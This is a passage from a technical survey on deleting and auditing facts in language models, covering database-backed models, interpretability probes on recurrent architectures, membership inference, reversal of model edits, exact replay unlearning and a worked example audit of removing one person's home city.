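Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds passages from documents to a model's prompt, but the model may also have the same facts in its weights and could still state them after an operator deletes the documents. An LMLM keeps fewer of these facts in its weights, so it is less able to state a fact after an operator deletes the record. It also looks up one fact at a time, so an operator can see which record it used.

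RAG can still work better when the answer needs more than a short fact. Zhao and colleagues gave a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model the four most relevant Wikipedia articles and compared it with an LMLM of the same size. RAG scored lower than the LMLM on FactScore (20.1% versus 23.9%) but higher on T-REx (75.8% versus 58.7%). RAG may have been at a disadvantage, since the model's scores without retrieval match those of OpenAI's released GPT-2 rather than those of the GPT-2 that Zhao and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia.

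Larger models also benefit from retrieval. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and varied how much they learned in training and how much they could look up. With retrieval, the smaller and less trained models gained more in the probability they assigned to the right answer, while the larger and better trained ones gained more in accuracy. A large model is therefore likely to draw on both its weights and the documents it retrieves, so someone correcting a fact has to consider what happens when the two disagree.

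Many organizations already have a database and want a model to answer from it. *KARLA* (2026) is designed for this situation and generates its training examples from the database. This approach can help correct facts, but removing a fact also requires that the model's weights don't contain it.

### A larger follow-up

The same group at Cornell University extended the method in *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which replaces triples with short pieces of text taken directly from documents. The model produces a single marker instead of writing out a request, and software uses the hidden state at that point to search the database. Their largest model had 360 million parameters and trained on 90 billion tokens of web text, and their largest database had about 2.2 billion entries.

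With a Wikipedia database, this model scored 21.7% on SimpleQA, a difficult factual test, while an ordinary model trained on the same web text scored 1.3%. Deleting records again let the model pass the TOFU test without losing general ability.

This work used more training data than the original study, but not a larger model, and it isn't an independent replication. No other group appears to have repeated the results, and nobody has published a version with billions of parameters trained from scratch. Feldman and colleagues describe their experiments as modest in scale.

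Finding the right record is also difficult, and a corrected record has no effect if the model doesn't retrieve it. Most of the model's errors on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, came from retrieving the wrong entry, and fewer came from not looking anything up. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), which also selects one fact per question from a separate store, warns that a wrong match becomes more likely as the store grows. It recommends its design for targeted updates more than for very large stores.

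### What deletion leaves behind

Both Cornell papers report tests of their models with the database switched off. The table compares each model with an ordinary one of about the same size, trained on the same text. LMLM is the 382-million-parameter model, and Co-LMLM is the 360-million-parameter one trained on web text.

| Test | Ordinary model | With database | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, FactScore | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
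| LMLM, T-REx | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
| Co-LMLM, FactScore | 11.9% | 33.3% | 16.2% |
| Co-LMLM, T-REx | 50.5% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
| Co-LMLM, TriviaQA | 18.6% | 36.9% | 9.2% |
| Co-LMLM, PopQA | 18.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |

Co-LMLM's weights probably still contain many facts. Feldman and colleagues take the large drops as evidence that the facts have moved to the database, but the comparison with the ordinary model is more relevant to deletion. Without its database, Co-LMLM still got about half as many TriviaQA questions right as the ordinary model, two-thirds as many T-REx statements, and nearly as many PopQA questions, and its FactScore was higher. Some of these answers may be guesses, since a person's name often suggests a nationality. But as with Engram, switching off the lookups puts the model in an unfamiliar condition, so the scores may also understate how much the weights contain. Zhao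 and colleagues also say that some factual knowledge remains in their models.

A model may still answer a question after the relevant record is deleted. In the factual tests of Co-LMLM, the model answered from its weights whenever the search found no close enough match.

Facts can get into the weights through text that was not annotated. Feldman and colleagues used an AI model to check the annotations in 25 Wikipedia articles, and it found that 19 of 723 facts (under 3%) had been missed completely. The language model trains normally on whatever the annotation misses, and a fact that appears in hundreds of documents has hundreds of chances to be missed. The questions used to train the search can also leak facts. In about 2% of the annotations checked, the question gave away the answer or something later in the document.

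Repetition makes deletion harder in the database too. Co-LMLM stores a separate entry for every marked passage, so "Paris" may appear in thousands of entries about the Eiffel Tower from different documents. Each entry records its source document, which helps with withdrawing a document, but removing a fact means finding and deleting every entry that states it.

A model might also infer a deleted fact from the records that remain. If the record that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris is deleted, but others place the tower on the Champ de Mars and the Champ de Mars in Paris, the model could recover the fact with two lookups. TOFU's questions don't test for this, and neither Cornell paper reports its own test. To prevent this, an operator would also have to delete some true and harmless records, which would make the model less useful.

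A triple can record which gene a virus carries, and a short passage can record a temperature or a dose, but much dangerous knowledge is skill, such as knowing how to plan an experiment, fix one that failed or find a flaw in a program. The training loss for these models leaves out names, dates and similar details but is designed to include the reasoning and language around them. Deleting records may therefore work much better for removing someone's personal details than for making a model incapable of helping with a weapon.

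## Auditing what a model knows before and after a change

An operator who deletes a record from a database can confirm that the record is gone, but not that the model has stopped knowing the fact. Finding that out takes an audit, which can address three questions:

- What does the model know? Asking it questions gives only a lower limit, because a model can know things that it fails to report.
- Where did a particular answer come from? The source could be the weights, the prompt, a table entry or a retrieved document.
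- Did a removal work, and will it last? Answering this takes test results from before the removal, and more tests after any later change.

### What each design lets an auditor inspect

Architecture makes the most visible difference to tracing an answer's source. The table compares the places where a model can hold information.

| Location | What an auditor can list | What they can switch off | What they can trace |
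|---|---|---|---|
| Dense weights | Matrices and neurons, but not facts | Neurons or layers, which usually serve many facts | The hidden states that affect an answer |
| Recurrent state | What each token writes, as numbers | One write or the whole state | How long a write survives |
| Experts | The experts that process each token | One expert or a group | The router's choices before and after a change |
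| Lookup table | The rows that a phrase fetches | Those rows | The fetched rows and the gate's setting |
| External database | Every record, as text | Any record | The record behind each lookup |

A log of lookups doesn't prove where an answer came from. If a model retrieves a record that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then answers "Paris", it might have given the same answer without the record. An auditor can change the record to "Rome" and ask again. If the answer changes, the model used the record. Otherwise, the answer probably came from the weights or another source.

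Switching off one source at a time can also mislead, because two sources may hold the same fact and the model can use one when the other is off. The auditor should therefore also test the model with every removable source off at once. Any knowledge left must come from the remaining weights, and models with tables and databases did keep some factual knowledge in this test. Auditing that knowledge poses the same problem as auditing a dense model.

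### Transformer tools on recurrent models

Most tools for examining a model's weights and hidden states were developed on transformers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of them on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV.

The test most relevant to an audit measured whether a tool could find the correct answer inside a model that gave a wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Mamba-2.8b and BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same text collection, on eleven types of question. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the hidden state, to recognize correct answers to easy questions in Alice's prompts, and applied them to hard questions in Bob's prompts.

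Each probe's score is how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe based on the difference between average hidden states scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. On questions about authors, Mamba's own output scored 0.21 in Bob's prompts, much worse than guessing, but the probe scored 0.82. So a recurrent model can represent a correct answer that it doesn't output, and an ordinary probe can often find it.

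The probe's accuracy was close to chance in both models on two kinds of arithmetic question. The probe may have missed the right answer, or the models may not have worked it out in Bob's prompts. An auditor who gets a negative result from a probe can't tell which of these happened either.

The second tool, the tuned lens, learns a formula for each layer that converts the hidden state into a prediction of the model's final output. It worked on Mamba and RWKV, and its predictions improved from layer to layer as they do in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, however, it mostly returned the words of the prompt. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that Mamba uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to predict output tokens, a design choice unrelated to recurrence.

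The third tool, which steers a model by adding a vector to its hidden state, had a somewhat smaller effect on the recurrent models than on the transformers for several behaviors. The study didn't test methods that trace a computation through individual components, and those components are where recurrent models differ most from transformers.

### Sparse features and recurrent memory

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, so an auditor could look for features related to a deleted subject.

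In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. For each Pythia feature, they searched for the Mamba feature whose activity matched it most closely across a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random starting points. By this measure, features differed only slightly more between the two architectures than between two training runs of the same one.

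But the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, punctuation mark or part of a word. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The result therefore supports carrying over tools that detect words more strongly than it supports carrying over tools that detect facts.

The study also found that Mamba, because of its convolution, often writes information about a token into its recurrent state only when it reads the next token. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in", an auditor looking for what the state gained from "Tower" might need to examine the update at "is".

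Fewer ready-made tools exist for Mamba than for transformers. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used a public autoencoder for Pythia-70m but had to train one for Mamba-130m, because no robust public version existed for its middle layers. The Pythia autoencoder had 32,768 features and the Mamba one had 12,288, so differences found between the models could partly come from the autoencoders.

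An ordinary autoencoder is also limited in models such as Gated DeltaNet because its features are vectors, while each token writes a matrix into the recurrent state. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) builds features with the same form as these writes, a column times a row. Young tested them in a small Qwen3.5 hybrid by replacing one of the model's own writes with a learned feature. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this kept the model's output closer to normal than deleting the write did. In a small Mamba-2 model, the figure was 88.1%.

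This makes single writes to a recurrent memory easier to study, but the method isn't ready for auditing. Doing better than deletion is a modest standard, and the replacement test did no better than chance in a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters. When Young repeated the training with different random seeds, fewer than 1% of the features matched closely, so two auditors could produce different lists of features for the same model. The method also examines what the model has stored from the current text, not the facts in its weights.

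The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists basic questions about recurrent models as unanswered, including how they store information in their states and how to trace causes across state updates.

### No complete inventory for transformers either

Even for transformers, nobody can produce a complete list of what a large model knows. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely because a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic uses these translations in its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

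Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. An auditor who reads only a model's answers and written reasoning may therefore miss knowledge that the model used.

Auditing tools are improving. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out concepts a model is representing. The lens found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary. A linear map can still miss a fact, as the linear formulas tested on Mamba and Pythia often did.

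Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons directly, without first training an autoencoder, in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, auditors could trace answers more easily, but they would still need to show that no combination of neurons supplies a deleted fact.

### Testing for memorized text

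An auditor may want to know whether a model memorized a particular document, not just a fact. One common test gives the model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checks whether it reproduces the next 32 exactly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) used this test on Pythia but questioned whether this strict definition of memorization is robust. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models also memorize more abstract internal states, which tests for exact wording may not detect.

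Another approach, membership inference, tries to tell whether a text was in the training data. It usually relies on the model assigning higher probability to its training text than to other text. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested attacks of this kind on Pythia models partway through their first pass through the training data, which let the researchers compare passages the models had already trained on with similar ones they had not. No attack did significantly better than chance at any size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Finding no sign of a document with such a test after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the document was removed, because the test would probably have found no sign of it before.

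Membership inference works better on text used for fine-tuning, since the auditor can compare the model with its earlier version. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on transformers alone to recognize fine-tuning text. The classifier also worked on Mamba-2.8B, RWKV-4-3B and RecurrentGemma-2B without further training. The paper attributes this to the fact that all these models learn by raising the probability of their training text, however they compute it. Tests that use only output probabilities should therefore carry over between architectures. *AttenMIA* (2026) instead uses attention patterns, which a pure Mamba model doesn't have in the same form.

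No published study appears to have compared memorization in a transformer and a state-space model with matched training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) tested Pythia-1b and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, but it trained the LSTM from scratch and only fine-tuned Pythia, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture. *Repeat After Me* (2024) found that Pythia models copied random letters from a prompt better than Mamba models did, but this task tests how well a model retains its prompt, not what it memorized in training.

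Pythia-2.8b and Mamba-2.8b would suit a direct comparison. Researchers could give both models the openings of passages from the Pile and count how often each model continues the passage exactly. They would also need similar passages that neither model had seen, because Mamba predicts text better and might complete more passages without having memorized them.

### One mask that reverses many edits

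An edited model can pass every test question and still contain the old fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* by looking for a small set of weights that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on.

Their mask is a grid of ones and zeros with one entry for each weight in an edited matrix. Multiplying each weight by its entry sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For ROME, the researchers trained a single mask on 3,000 separate edits. They trained it to make the original answer more likely than the edited one again, set as few weights as possible to zero, and keep the model's other output close to normal. They then applied the mask to edits of facts that were not in its training data.

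| Method | Model | Weights set to zero in the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Original top prediction restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The paper describes the result as over 70% of unseen edits, but ROME on Qwen2.5 falls slightly short of that.

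The mask contains no information about the test facts, so the old answer, that Marie Curie discovered radium, must have come from knowledge that the edit left in place. An edit counts as reversed when the model gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one, which would happen about half the time in a model with no knowledge of either. The last column is harder to explain by chance, because the model's top prediction comes from its whole vocabulary. But that prediction isn't always the fact itself. The unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of only 4.5%.

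Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits draw too much attention to the new answer in later layers, which suppresses the old one. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA, the mask removed most of this extra attention and left the later MLPs working roughly as before. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that attention supplies most of the support for an edited answer. When the mask stayed in place during new ROME edits, their success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

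The unseen facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, and all three models are transformers. Nobody appears to have tried this on Mamba, which has no attention mechanism for an edit to direct toward the new answer. Trying it there would be a good test of whether suppression depends on attention or generally happens when a fact is overridden.

Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tokens Remember* that splitting a question into different tokens can expose a model's old knowledge after editing or unlearning.

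### When erased facts partly return

A removal that passes an audit may not survive the next change to the model. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, tested this in July with a method called AI Engram. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with DeepSeek's Engram table. Here, an "engram" is the estimated trace of a concept in a model's ordinary weights. For a matrix *W*, the estimate is

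*W*₊ = *W* Σ₊ (Σ₊ + Σ₋)†

where Σ₊ is the covariance of the layer's inputs on text about the concept, Σ₋ is the covariance on other text, and † marks a pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also handles directions with no data. To erase the concept, the method weakens this part of the matrix.

Schessl erased the Eiffel Tower's location from three small transformers, then a fact about the Colosseum, then one about insulin. After each erasure, he measured the models' loss on the answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower. A higher loss means the model assigns a lower probability to the right answer.

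In Qwen2-0.5B, the loss on the Eiffel Tower fact was 0.05 nats before any deletion and 8.91 after the first. It then fell to 5.21 and 4.85 after the other two deletions, although neither concerned the Eiffel Tower. The loss fell less steadily in Qwen3-0.6B, rising at one point but dropping from 13.20 to 9.88 after the insulin deletion. The effect was weak in TinyLlama-1.1B, which had barely learned the fact before the deletions.

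These are large changes in loss but small ones in probability. Qwen2's probability per answer token was about 95% originally, 0.01% after the deletion and 0.8% at the end. The model was then nearly 60 times more likely to produce the right answer than just after the deletion, but it would still almost never do so.

The fall in loss may also not mean that knowledge returned. A model guessing evenly among 152,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen2.5's vocabulary, would have a loss of 11.9. Qwen3's loss of 13.20 was worse than that, so further damage could have lowered it by spreading probability more evenly. Measuring the loss on wrong answers, such as "Berlin", would help separate the two explanations. The test also used only one question per fact, and Schessl had not recorded the partial return as a prediction in advance.

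The order of deletions mattered too. In Qwen3, he erased the facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in both orders. The loss on the Colosseum fact, which he had not touched, was 0.85 with one order and 6.50 with the other. An audit result therefore applies only to one version of a model with one history of changes. None of this evidence comes from recurrent models, MoE models or models with tables.

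### Exact deletion by replaying the training

A developer can get a stronger guarantee by going back to a point before the model saw the unwanted text and repeating the training without it. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, worked out how to do this so precisely that the result is identical, bit for bit, to a specified training run. The developer has to prepare during the original training:

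1. Save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model and of the optimizer, the program that adjusts its weights.
2. For each small batch, record which examples it contains and in what order, the random seed, the learning rate and its place in the sequence of updates.
3. When a deletion request arrives, load the last checkpoint from before the first affected update.
4. Repeat the recorded steps using a copy of the data without the deleted examples. Where one would have appeared, insert dummy text that contributes nothing to the loss.

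The dummy text keeps the other examples in their original places. The loss also has to be a sum over examples, because removing one from an average would change the weight of the others.

To check the result, Abdullah X made a separate run that used the full data but gave the deleted examples no weight. For a Pythia model, the result matched this run exactly in all 2.8 billion parameters and in the optimizer's state. The method also gave exact matches for Pythia-160M and Llama 3.2 1B.

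Replay can take almost as long as the original training. If the deleted examples occupy *m* random positions among *T*, the first is expected at position (*T* + 1)/(*m* + 1). The developer must repeat the run from there, which on average means repeating about *m*/(*m* + 1) of it. That is half the run for one example and about 95% for 20. Deleting a random 5% of the Pythia-2.8b data took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

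The guarantee covers only the recorded training. The experiments started with public pretrained models, so anything those models had learned in pretraining remained. The experiments also ran on a single GPU, and training is harder to repeat exactly when many processors work together.

As with FlexOlmo, removing a document does not guarantee that the model loses its facts. Exact deletion of 400 of TOFU's 4,000 examples from Llama's fine-tuning hardly changed the model's scores on those examples. The fine-tuning had been very gentle, so the model may never have learned much about the authors in those examples. Abdullah X draws no conclusion from these scores because he did not test the model before fine-tuning.

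The proof requires the same starting point, the same recorded inputs, and training steps that always give the same result. It doesn't involve attention or MLPs, so it should also apply to Mamba or to an MoE model that meets these conditions, although the experiments used only transformers. This kind of replay is impossible without the records, whatever the architecture. Architecture can still affect how much work removal takes, since a developer can delete a contributor's expert from FlexOlmo without any replay.

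### A worked audit of one deletion

Suppose Mira Tal, an imaginary person, asks a developer to remove from its model the fact that she lives in Lyon. The model is a hybrid with experts, a lookup table and an external database. The figures below are invented.

1. **Measure what the model knows.** Starting each time with an empty context, ask where Tal lives in 20 different wordings, and let the model write out its answers. Ask reversed questions too, such as which person with her job lives in Lyon. Then ask about ten people who don't exist but have similar names. Suppose the model says "Lyon" in 85% of its answers about Tal and 5% of its answers about the others. The second figure estimates how often it would guess Lyon without knowing anything about her.

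2. **Find the sources.** Search the database and the training text for statements of the fact, and for records that imply it, such as one that places her employer in Lyon. List the table rows that her name fetches and the experts that process it. Switch off the database, then the table rows, then both. If the model still says "Lyon" in 40% of its answers, some of the knowledge is probably in the remaining weights.

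3. **Make the change.** Delete the records, change the table rows and apply an unlearning method to the weights. Write down every step in order. Keep the old model in a secure place until the audit is over, because later tests need it for comparison.

4. **Repeat the questions.** The target is about 5%, not zero. A model that never connects Tal with Lyon may have learned to avoid the answer, which is itself a clue. Check facts about her that should remain, other residents of Lyon, and the model's general ability.

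5. **Look for hidden knowledge.** Send the questions through the experts that handled them before the change. Train a probe on other people's home cities and apply it to Tal and to the imaginary people. It should read both the hidden state and the recurrent state, including at the token after her name. If the developer used ROME or MEMIT, train a mask on practice edits and see whether it brings "Lyon" back.

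6. **Test relearning.** Fine-tune one copy of the model on facts about other people, then ask about Tal again. Fine-tune another copy on the statement that she lives in Lyon, and further copies on similar statements about the imaginary people. If the model learns Tal's city in 5 steps and the others in about 30, a trace of the fact probably remains.

7. **Test again after later changes.** Run steps 4 to 6 on the exact version that the developer plans to release. Repeat at least the questions and the probe after every later edit or round of training.

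If the model passes step 4 but fails step 5 or 6, the developer can tell Tal that the model no longer gives out her city in ordinary use, but not that the information is gone. That may be acceptable temporarily if the model stays on the developer's own servers. If outsiders will be able to download the weights, the developer should go back to step 3 before releasing them.
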